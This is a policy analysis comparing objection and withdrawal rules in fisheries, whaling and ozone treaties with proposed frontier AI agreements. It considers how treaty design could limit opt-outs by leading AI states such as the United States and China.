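| South Pacific | Inconsistency with the treaty or the law of the sea, discrimination | Equivalent | A panel, automatically |
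| Atlantic tunas (not in force) | Inconsistency with international law, discrimination, practical inability or a different approach, security | At least as effective, described where practicable | Nobody |
| High seas agreement | Inconsistency with the agreement or the law of the sea, discrimination, practical inability | Equivalent, where practicable | Nobody, but the objection lapses unless renewed every three years |

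### Review without an opt-out

Under the treaty of the Western and Central Pacific tuna commission, adopted in 2000, a member that voted against a measure or missed the meeting has 30 days to ask for a review panel. The member can argue only that the measure is discriminatory or inconsistent with the treaty or the law of the sea. Negotiators in the Northwest Atlantic and the South Pacific rejected this model.

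If the panel finds nothing wrong, the measure binds every member 30 days later, including the one that complained. If the panel recommends a change, the commission must make it or revoke the measure. Either way, the same rule applies to every member, so none gains an advantage over its competitors by opting out.

The disadvantage is that no member has to apply the measure until the review is over, so one government with a weak case can delay a rule that all the others want. In the South Pacific, by contrast, a pending review does not delay the measure for the other members.

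The treaty also leaves its model untested on the decisions that governments most often object to elsewhere, because total allowable catches and their division among members still require consensus. Members have agreed to obey the majority on other matters, such as fishing gear, but each keeps a veto over its share of the catch.

### The Antarctic deadlock

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources decides all matters of substance by consensus, so any member can block a measure. In July 2013 it held a special meeting in Bremerhaven, Germany, on two proposed marine reserves, in the Ross Sea and off East Antarctica. Russia questioned whether the commission had the legal power to create them, and the meeting ended without a decision.

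The members agreed on the Ross Sea reserve in 2016, after its supporters had made it smaller and accepted that it would expire after 35 years. The East Antarctic proposal did not pass, and China and Russia continued to oppose it. *Prospects of the high seas treaty decisively reducing the negative biodiversity impacts* notes that critics have accused China of being unwilling to support more reserves in the Southern Ocean.

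This commission is one of the two that combine consensus with a right to object. China and Russia could therefore have let the East Antarctic reserve go ahead and then opted out of it, but they blocked it for everyone. They may have wanted to avoid a precedent, or the criticism that fishing in a reserve would bring. The case is some evidence against the view that a right to object makes states more willing to let ambitious measures pass.

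### Ozone controls that bind every party

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 2(9) lets the parties tighten these limits through "adjustments", which bind every party, normally six months after official notification. Parties cannot object to an adjustment or make reservations to the protocol, so a government that cannot accept an adjustment has to persuade the others to change it or withdraw from the treaty.

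The parties have used this power on important matters. The original protocol required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. Having countries ratify each step would have taken much longer.

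Several features made this acceptable. The parties must seek consensus first, and they have adopted adjustments that way. If they vote, they need a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The 1987 text instead required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, so a coalition of small consumers could not impose cuts on the large ones.

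Adjustments can change limits only for chemicals the protocol already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. A government therefore knows in advance which industries an adjustment could affect.

The protocol also allows exemptions, but the parties must approve them collectively. Methyl bromide, a pesticide, was due to be phased out in industrialised countries in 2005. The United States said some of its farmers had no adequate substitute. After difficult negotiations, the parties approved American exemptions for 2005 that exceeded a third of the country's 1991 consumption. A powerful state thus obtained much of what an objection would have given it, but it had to justify specific uses and seek approval again for later ones.

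Staying out or leaving was also unattractive. The protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and since the early 1990s a fund has helped developing countries pay for substitutes. Every UN member state has joined.

### What theories of treaty design predict

In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer treats a right to leave as a kind of insurance. Governments do not know how burdensome a treaty will become, so they may be more willing to join and accept demanding obligations if they can leave. But if leaving is too easy, they may do so whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, which makes their promises less valuable to other members. In *Not Fully Committed?* (2006), Helfer applies similar reasoning to reservations, which let a state manage the same risk when it joins.

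An objection lets a member opt out of a single measure it opposes without leaving the treaty, so it may prevent some withdrawals. But objecting is also easier than withdrawing, which makes abuse more likely.

In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner model a trade agreement that lets a government temporarily break its commitments when pressure at home is unusually strong, provided it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. In the model, if the penalty is too low, governments break their commitments too often and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, a government under severe pressure may abandon the agreement altogether.

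On this view, the whaling convention makes objecting too easy. Panels and renewals make it a little harder, mainly by adding legal work and public criticism. Without a right to object, a state could avoid being bound by a rule only by leaving the treaty. Japan's departure from the whaling commission shows that a major participant will sometimes leave, though it does not show that a narrower right would have kept Japan in.

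### How well do the cases fit?

The evidence only partly supports the prediction about membership. Governments insisted on a right to object in the Northwest Atlantic and the South Pacific, and the high seas agreement, which includes such a right, attracted ratifications quickly. A statement to a November 2025 meeting, published by ICCAT (2025), contrasted those ratifications with the few that the Atlantic tuna protocol had received. But the two texts differ in much more than their objection clauses, and the Atlantic protocol would also allow objections.

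A treaty can also attract wide membership without a right to object. The Western and Central Pacific commission, which controls access to valuable fish, includes China, Japan, the EU and the United States. The Montreal Protocol, which combined trade restrictions on non-members with funding for developing countries, includes every country. A treaty that offers its members less may need to give them more freedom to opt out.

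The evidence is mixed on whether objection rights lead to stricter rules. A majority adopted the whaling moratorium over the opposition of the main whaling states, which would have been impossible if decisions required consensus. In the Indian Ocean, members have weakened or withdrawn proposals before a vote because others threatened to object. The right to object helps a majority adopt strict rules if it is prepared to go ahead without the dissenters, but if the measure would be pointless without them, their threat to opt out works much like a veto.

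The prediction about compliance is easier to support, because an objection reduces the number of states that have to obey. But high compliance does not necessarily mean a treaty is better. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply with an agreement because it requires little more than they would have done anyway.

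All these comparisons are uncertain because states choose rules they expect to be able to comply with. The Montreal Protocol's parties may have accepted binding adjustments because they expected the cost of replacing CFCs to fall. DuPont, the largest producer, had already announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. A treaty on a harder problem might not succeed by copying that clause.

Schatz warns that nobody has studied in depth how decision rules affect the performance of fisheries commissions, and that the commissions differ in their members and tasks. The Northwest Atlantic might offer a better test, because the rules of its treaty changed in 2017 while most of the members stayed the same. But fish stocks and relations between the members also changed, and governments may have agreed to narrow the right to object only once they no longer expected to need it.

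The negotiations in the Northwest Atlantic and the South Pacific are more direct evidence of what governments want. The governments in both considered a text without an opt-out but chose to keep a limited right to object. They clearly valued that right, but nobody tested whether any of them would have refused to join without it.

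## What do AI agreements and treaty proposals say about opting out?

As of December 2026, no treaty sets binding limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, so the evidence on opt-outs comes from a broader AI convention and from draft treaties. The convention leaves much of the work on frontier models outside its scope. The most detailed draft would give the United States and China a veto over every change to the rules, and would require any state that withdrew to give up its large clusters of AI chips.

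### Two texts compared

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened its AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention sets general duties, such as making AI systems transparent and ensuring accountability for the harm they do, but it does not limit how capable a model may be.

The other text, which no government has adopted, is the fifteen-article draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work on AI much smarter than people. The draft would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Inspectors would monitor every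 chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Question | Council of Europe convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| How do the main rules change? | Every party accepts the amendment (Article 28) | The United States and China agree on the amendment (Article XIV) |
| Who can refuse a change? | Any party, and the change then fails for all | The United States or China, and the change then fails for all |
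| How does a state leave? | By a notice that takes effect after three to four months (Article 35) | By 12 months' notice, citing extraordinary events (Article XV) |
| What happens to a state that leaves? | Its duties end | It gives up its large chip clusters, and others may still act against it (Articles XII and XV) |

Neither text gives parties a right to object to an amendment.

### The convention's built-in exemptions

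An amendment to the Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect 30 days after "all Parties have informed the Secretary General of their acceptance", so one party can block it by doing nothing. Under the whaling convention, a government that does not object to an amendment is bound by it.

The convention allows one reservation, for federal states, whose central governments must still apply the convention. Under Article 34, "no other reservation may be made", so a state could not leave and rejoin with an exemption of its own, as Iceland did with the whaling moratorium.

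Parties have less need of reservations, however, because Article 3 gives them freedom in how they treat private companies. They must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on those authorities' behalf. For all other private companies, Article 3(1)(b) lets a party either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. Each party declares its choice when it joins and may change it at any time.

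This is only a partial exemption, since the other measures must fit the convention's purpose and the party must report on them within two years of joining. But Article 29 leaves disputes to negotiation or another peaceful means the parties choose, so no court automatically has jurisdiction to rule on whether the measures are adequate. The option to use other measures matters a great deal for frontier AI because private companies build most of the leading models.

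Three further exclusions apply to states and companies alike:

- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still comply with international law (Article 3(2)).
- The convention does not cover research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Article 3(3)).
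- National defence is outside the convention altogether (Article 3(4)).

A government that relies on these exclusions does not have to meet a deadline or convince a review panel, as a government objecting to a South Pacific fisheries measure must. The convention might also never apply to a very powerful model that a company trains and keeps for internal use.

For some states, joining is harder than leaving. Under Article 31, a country outside the Council of Europe that took no part in the drafting, such as China, can join only if every existing party agrees to invite it.

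### A veto for the United States and China

The MIRI draft assumes that an AI treaty has two key actors, meaning states that must comply for the treaty to achieve its purpose. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit others. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect "upon consensus of the Executive Council". Other parties may recommend amendments, but the Council is "not obligated to adopt them".

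A country outside the Council could therefore be bound by a rule it opposed, with no vote and no right to object. Its only way out would be to withdraw. But the United States and China would never face a new permanent rule without their consent. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects where frontier AI is developed, and argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer states have to approve a change.

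Technical limits can change more quickly. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the computing cap immediately for 30 days. The change would then lapse unless both Council members approved it. Objections in the whaling and fisheries commissions delay a measure before it starts, whereas an emergency change would take effect first and face a veto later. The draft does not make clear whether the United States or China could end the change before the 30 days were up, since Article III also gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions.

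Scher and colleagues count the consensus rule as a strength because it stops either government from relaxing the limits alone, but it also stops either from tightening them alone. The draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a fixed cap would after three years allow models that originally needed 27 times as much computing. The draft also bans much of the research behind such improvements, so the danger from a fixed cap depends on how well that ban works.

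The veto also covers enforcement. Article X requires the Council's consensus to inspect a suspected site, so either government could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries gather their own intelligence. Article XII also lets any party act against a suspected violation before the Council has reviewed the case.

An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, distributed power more widely. It appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and proposed a conference of all parties that would elect the Executive Council and revise the treaty's annexes on the Council's recommendation (*Article III*). The drafters wrote that they were "not well-versed in international law". The later draft is probably easier for the United States and China to accept, but it gives every other government less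 power.

### The price of leaving

Under Article XV of the MIRI draft, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", wording that comes from arms-control treaties. Because the party makes this judgement itself, the condition does not restrain it much.

During its 12 months' notice, a withdrawing state must help the others certify that it "will be unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems". It must transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. Japan, by comparison, kept its fleet when it left the whaling commission and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

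The other parties could still take "Protective Actions" against a former member if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Article XII lists cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, with force as a last resort. Parties promise not to retaliate against such actions or treat them as provocations, but a state that has left would no longer be bound by that promise, and attacking a nuclear-armed state could be extremely dangerous.

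Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. North Korea, for example, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

The clause might work against a small country that depends on imported chips. It seems much less likely to work against the two Council members, because each would have to cooperate in its own disarmament. Article XV also leaves open whether a Council member would keep its veto during its year of notice. If it did, it could refuse to approve any place for its chips.

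### Leaving because an outsider catches up

A state might also claim a right to leave under the general law of treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The article applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain.

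The paper suggests that a likely case would be one in which a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. This would be a strong political reason to leave but a weak legal one. Negotiators would almost certainly foresee the danger, and the MIRI draft provides for it by denying AI chips to non-members and allowing action against them. An outsider's progress would also make the members' obligations more burdensome without obviously changing the obligations themselves.

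*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* also rates possible exit conditions by how accurately they track the risk from AI, whether they have precedents, how far they preserve sovereignty and how easily others can verify them. One option is to set no condition, so the agreement ends only when every party consents. The paper rates this medium for accuracy, high for verifiability and low for precedent and sovereignty. This is the closest of the proposals to a limit that a state could not lawfully escape, and its low rating for sovereignty suggests why governments might refuse it.

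### What governments and companies have signed

Leading states and companies have made much weaker commitments than these drafts propose. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company that changes its mind does not need an opt-out clause.

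Opinions of the accord differ. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls this path to self-regulation a positive step in many ways. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, for the news site Axios, Basu (2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

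On 9 November 2026 the French president's office, the Élysée, published a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked a means of enforcement.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government also published on Government.nl, acknowledges that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks. On that view, a few companies' promises cannot replace an agreement among the leading states.

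In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework within a year to manage AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested they could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

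Speaking to the Security Council the next day, Guterres asked for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons but used the looser word "framework" for AI risks in general, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A framework need not be a treaty, but if governments choose a treaty, they will have to decide who can opt out of its rules.

### Would leading states accept limits they could not escape?

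Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them to halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that no country has an interest in building machines that escape its control, although each fears falling behind its rivals.

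In a Newsweek opinion article, *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) is more optimistic about the precedents. Fauchet notes that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and takes this as evidence that the world can restrain a dangerous technology. But the nuclear powers kept their weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has a withdrawal clause, so the example doesn't show that rivals who can exercise restraint will also accept limits without an exit. Fauchet also warns that American limits would be "symbolic at best" if China, Europe and others followed different rules, and expects any standard to need revising within a year or two.

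Another argument for acceptance is that governments could check each other's compliance. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that rules on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. If so, a government would have less reason to fear that its rivals were secretly ignoring the limits, though it might still want a way out in case its interests changed.

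Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, is more doubtful about what the leading states will accept. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that it was too late to ask for a safety pause while the United States and China were accelerating their work on AI. He proposed a UN framework convention to build institutions that could set safeguards and standards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

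The AI industry is divided too. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), the heads of Nvidia and Meta favour pressing ahead, whereas some executives with ties to OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have called for slower development. A government that wanted to refuse limits could find support from some of its largest companies.

The American record so far supports the sceptics, since the White House has chosen a voluntary accord with no legally binding rules. Scher and colleagues could reply that they would expect this from a government that does not yet believe the danger is real. The disagreement depends on whether leaders come to see superintelligence as a threat to their own country even if they build it first. If they do, they would have little wish to escape a limit that also bound their rivals. If they see it mainly as an advantage,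 they are unlikely to accept a treaty under which leaving means giving up their chips.

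## Which rules could constrain an opt-out by a leading AI state?

No treaty rule could force a leading AI state to follow a limit it was determined to refuse, but some rules could make refusal less attractive. The most promising rules make each leading state's obligation depend on the others'. A limit would take effect only once all of them had accepted it, and if one later opted out, its rivals would no longer be bound either. A ban on selling chips to an objector could hurt China badly but would probably not keep the United States from opting out. Expert review is better suited to disputes over a limit's details than to a refusal of the limit itself.

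### How AI differs from fishing

Computing power is much more concentrated than fishing. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reports that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. In the Indian Ocean, by comparison, the EU's share of the yellowfin tuna limit is 16.7 per cent. The closest parallel is Antarctic whaling in 1958, when the five objectors owned all the factory fleets.

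Rivalry also matters more in AI than in whaling or fishing. A country that keeps to its catch limit while another ignores it loses fish and income, but one that keeps to an AI limit while its rival does not might fall behind in military and economic power. One opt-out could therefore lead others to abandon their own limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts American models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

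Some harm from AI may be impossible to undo, whereas an overfished stock can recover, as South Pacific jack mackerel did. A dangerous AI model could be copied, and Scher and colleagues argue that once such a model exists, governments must control its use as well as limit training. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but the possibility makes long objection periods risky. The whaling convention's procedure can last 210 days. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate it would double in 210 days.

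AI development is also harder to observe than fishing. An inspector can board a trawler and weigh the fish, but nobody can tell from outside a data centre what its chips are computing. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips. Research into better training methods would be even harder to detect, because it might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. Even counting chips is difficult. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total computing power.

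Opt-outs from an AI agreement may be easier to constrain because advanced chips depend on very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* adds that American companies dominate chip design, South Korean ones make the memory, Japan leads in ultra-pure materials, and the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on lithography, the machines that print circuits. New factories take years to build, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the American think tank CNAS. A fishing boat that cannot refuel in one port can try another, but a country cut off from these companies could not quickly replace them, though it could still use the chips it already had.

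### Narrowing what a state can refuse

AI proposals contain only some of the rules that could limit an opt-out. The case for the others is inference from whaling and fisheries.

A treaty could forbid objections to its core limits and allow them only to technical annexes, such as reporting forms. A leading state could then escape a change to a core limit only by leaving the treaty. The Montreal Protocol works this way for the chemicals it already covers. In their draft, Scher and colleagues similarly separate the main articles from technical definitions that an expert body can change quickly, and they cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent.

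Their draft also shows how hard it is to separate core obligations from technical details, because it treats the computing cap, the most important number in the treaty, as a technical detail. A state that could object to the cap, or to the way inspectors count computing operations, could escape the core limit without formally refusing it, so both the cap and the counting method would have to be part of the core. Leading states would then probably demand a veto over them, as members of the Western and Central Pacific tuna commission kept a veto over catch limits when they gave up the right to object.

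A treaty could also accept only certain grounds for objecting. The South Pacific fisheries treaty accepts two, discrimination and illegality. Under such a rule, a leading state could not refuse a limit simply because it disliked the limit. But a training limit affects only states with enough chips to reach it, so a leading state could nearly always argue that the limit discriminates in practice. An AI treaty should not copy the security ground in the Atlantic tuna protocol. Almost any limit on frontier AI affects national security, so a state could use that ground to justify almost any refusal.

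### What applies during an objection

An AI treaty could keep a measure binding on the objector until a review ended, so that a leading state would gain no time by objecting on weak grounds. The South Pacific treaty partly does this, since an objector must obey the parts of a measure it has not challenged. The 30-day emergency cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues would also bind every party at once.

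This rule is hard on an objector with a good case. The South Pacific reviews took between 69 and 82 days, at least a third of the American lead over China. The United States would keep that lead if China had to obey the same limit, but it might worry about countries outside the treaty. A leading state could also ignore the measure during the review, and the panel could not stop it.

An agreement could also let the objector replace the limit with its own alternative measure, provided that the measure is equivalent, as fisheries treaties require, and that inspectors can check it. This would suit a leading state that accepts the purpose of a limit but prefers another method. The inspections could follow the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would require a government to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the inspected state would have to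 approve the members of the team.

The weakness is that nobody knows how to compare a lower computing cap with the stronger safeguards a leading state might offer in its place. South Pacific panels could compare catches in tonnes, but an AI panel would have to judge how much safety the safeguards provide. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A panel that relied on the first result would have approved safeguards that soon failed.

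Objections could also expire unless the objector renewed them, as they do every three years under the high seas agreement. Three years is too long for AI, because computing capacity growing 3.3-fold a year would increase about 36-fold in that time. Six months or a year would be better, though a determined government would still renew its objection each time.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* instead proposes that the agreement expire after five years unless the parties agree on conditions for relaxing the limits or extend it by two years. A state that disliked the limits would have less reason to opt out early, since it could wait for the agreement to expire. But it could also refuse the extension, and then the limits would end for everyone.

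### Tying the leading states to each other

An AI agreement could require certain named states to accept a limit before the limit takes effect. No leading state would then have to follow the limit while a named rival was not bound by it. The 1946 whaling convention similarly could not take effect until the five governments it named had joined. For later changes, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that the parties could designate a group of states whose agreement would be enough to move the treaty to its next phase.

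The drawback of naming states is that each one gets a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and it still has not done so. An AI treaty should therefore name as few states as possible, perhaps only the United States and China. A named state could still keep a limit from ever taking effect, but the other parties would at least be spared the burden of a measure that could not work.

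The counterpart of this rule releases the other parties when a key actor opts out. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, let any party end it for everyone with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. Under such a rule, an AI state could not leave and still benefit from its rivals' restraint.

This would deter a government that preferred shared limits to a race, but not one that expected to win the race. Once that government left, no limits would remain for anyone, as happened with warships after Japan gave notice. A milder version, which no AI proposal discussed here contains, would free the other parties only to match what the objector did. They would need good information about its training runs, so an objection to a limit should never release a state from its duty to report. Norway's objection to the whaling moratorium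 is a partial precedent, since Norway still had to report on whale products.

### Making refusal more expensive

The 2026 mackerel measure forbids other members from helping Russian vessels that exceed a limit Russia has refused. An equivalent rule for AI would forbid parties from selling chips or renting computing power to an objector. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something close to this, a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose parties would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that had not been found to comply with safeguards. That proposal mainly concerns states outside the agreement, so extending it to a member that lawfully objects is an inference from the mackerel case.

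Such a ban would hurt China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, the figure could stay around 1 per cent through 2028. The ban would also have to cover rented computing power, or an objector could train its models in foreign data centres. Five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the United States would have to enforce most of the rental ban. An objector would keep the chips it already had, which would give it a reason to stockpile more before objecting.

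Withdrawal rules have to be as strict as objection rules, because otherwise a state that could not object might leave. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and surrender chips. There is also some precedent for keeping a state bound after its notice period ends. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state at war when its withdrawal is due stays bound until the war ends, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

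*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* favours a four-month notice period for withdrawal. It considers the case of a state outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest project of this kind took around four months, so a member with a longer notice period might still be waiting to withdraw when the outsider was ready to train. The paper favours having no right to withdraw if no outsider has a realistic chance of catching up.

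Both notice periods have a sound purpose. Twelve months gives the remaining parties time to respond to a departure, and four months protects all of them against an outsider. A treaty could serve both purposes by keeping the longer period and letting the parties jointly raise the limit if an outsider caught up. But a notice period does not restrain a government willing to break the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, since little else would make them comply.

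### An invented example with ten parties

Suppose that a treaty has ten parties, which together hold all the world's frontier computing power. Party A has 50 per cent, Party B has 30 per cent, and the other eight share the remaining 20 per cent. The parties vote 8 to 2 to lower an existing limit on training, which is enough to pass under either a two-thirds or a three-quarters rule. A and B object. If a rule exempts them from the lower limit, the old one still applies to them. The last column of the table is inferred from the whaling and fisheries cases.

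| Rule | Who must obey the lower limit | Computing power it covers | What A and B would probably do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling convention | The other eight | 20% | Train up to the old limit for as long as they like |
| Nullification by more than a third | The other eight, or nobody if two more parties object | 20% or 0% | Persuade two of the eight to object |
| South Pacific review | The other eight, and all ten if the panel rejects the objections | 20% during the review, then up to 100% | Claim discrimination and, if they lose, comply or leave |
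| Mackerel-style ban on assistance | The other eight, which must also stop supplying A and B | 20% | Stockpile chips, look for other suppliers and retaliate |
| No right to object | All ten | 100% until A or B leaves | Comply, give notice or cheat |

Under the whaling rule, if A alone objected, the lower limit would cover 50 per cent of computing power, because B would have to obey it. But A's objection would give B another 90 days to object, and B would have a strong reason to do so. Some of the eight might follow, as competitors did in the Antarctic in 1958.

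Nullification would need four objections, so A and B would need two of the other eight parties to join them. If the eight were all the same size, those two would hold 5 per cent of computing power between them, and their choice would decide whether the measure survived. A and B could offer them chips or cheap computing in return for objecting. A rule based on computing power instead of the number of parties, like the 15 per cent clause in the Indian Ocean's yellowfin measure, would let either A or B void the limit alone.

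A and B would have a real chance before a South Pacific panel. They could argue that the limit discriminates against them because none of the eight parties that voted for it was able to reach it. Russia won a finding of discrimination in 2023 after a somewhat similar vote. If the panel also accepted the alternative measures A and B proposed, the lower limit would still cover only 20 per cent of computing power, and the alternatives would cover the rest. If the panel found the limit unlawful, the parties would have to meet again.

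The effect of the ban on assistance depends on what the eight produce. If they make the lithography machines, the chips and the memory, A and B will struggle to expand, although their 80 per cent share will not shrink at once. If the eight only buy chips, the ban will have almost no effect. A and B could also help each other, but they are rivals. If B depended more on imports, it might accept the lower limit in exchange for supplies, which would raise the share covered to 50 per cent.

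Without a right to object, the lower limit would formally cover everything. If withdrawal required a year's notice, A and B would have to obey the limit for at least that year. If both then left, it would cover 20 per cent again. More likely, A and B would have foreseen this danger before joining and demanded a veto. The vote would then have failed, and the old limit would still bind all ten parties. That may be little worse than the result under the whaling rule if the other eight were too small to reach the lower limit anyway.

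### Would powerful states join?

Governments in the Northwest Atlantic and the South Pacific would not give up their right to object to fisheries decisions, so it is hard to see why the United States or China would give up a similar right over AI. The whaling and fisheries cases offer no good answer, and the best reply comes from arms control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* argues that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an intolerable risk. President Kennedy reportedly thought there had been at least a one-in-three chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war. If leaders came to fear AI as much, they would care less about keeping the right to opt out.

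Until then, a treaty could tighten its rules in steps. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path in which the United States and China first share information, then notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate binding limits. The right to object would do little harm while members only had to share information, and it could end when the limits began. Their draft does not include this idea. However, a government might join for the early stages and refuse to enter the later ones.

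A leading state that joined and objected could still be better than one that stayed outside. It would have to report its training runs and might have to admit inspectors, so the other members would know more about what it was doing. This argument fails if membership mainly gives the state a vote it can use to weaken the rules for everyone else.

### Could sanctions work against those who control the supply chain?

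The evidence is discouraging for any attempt to sanction the United States. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* examines the talks of 2022 to 2024 in which Washington pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of ASML's lithography machines to China. Only ASML makes the most advanced machines, so the Dutch should have had a strong position. But none of the former American officials Dylan interviewed mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for restraint. One described an American rule controlling foreign goods made with American technology as a "pistol on the table".

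ASML itself depends on American technology, including a light source built in San Diego. Cutting off the United States would have hurt the Netherlands at least as much. Dylan concludes that a smaller country has real leverage only if three things are true:

- The leading power cannot easily replace what the country supplies.
- Losing the supply would cost the leading power more than it cost the country.
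- The country can withstand retaliation, at least for a while.

This was one negotiation between allies, and it did not test what several suppliers could do together. The United States could not build leading chips in large numbers if the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all stopped supplying it. These four might meet the first two conditions. The third is much harder to meet, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American military protection and the Netherlands is a NATO ally.

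A ban on China would be more likely to work, because China is, by Epoch AI's estimate, 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. But China can retaliate too. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, notes that the restrictions were suspended for only a year, until the end of 2026.

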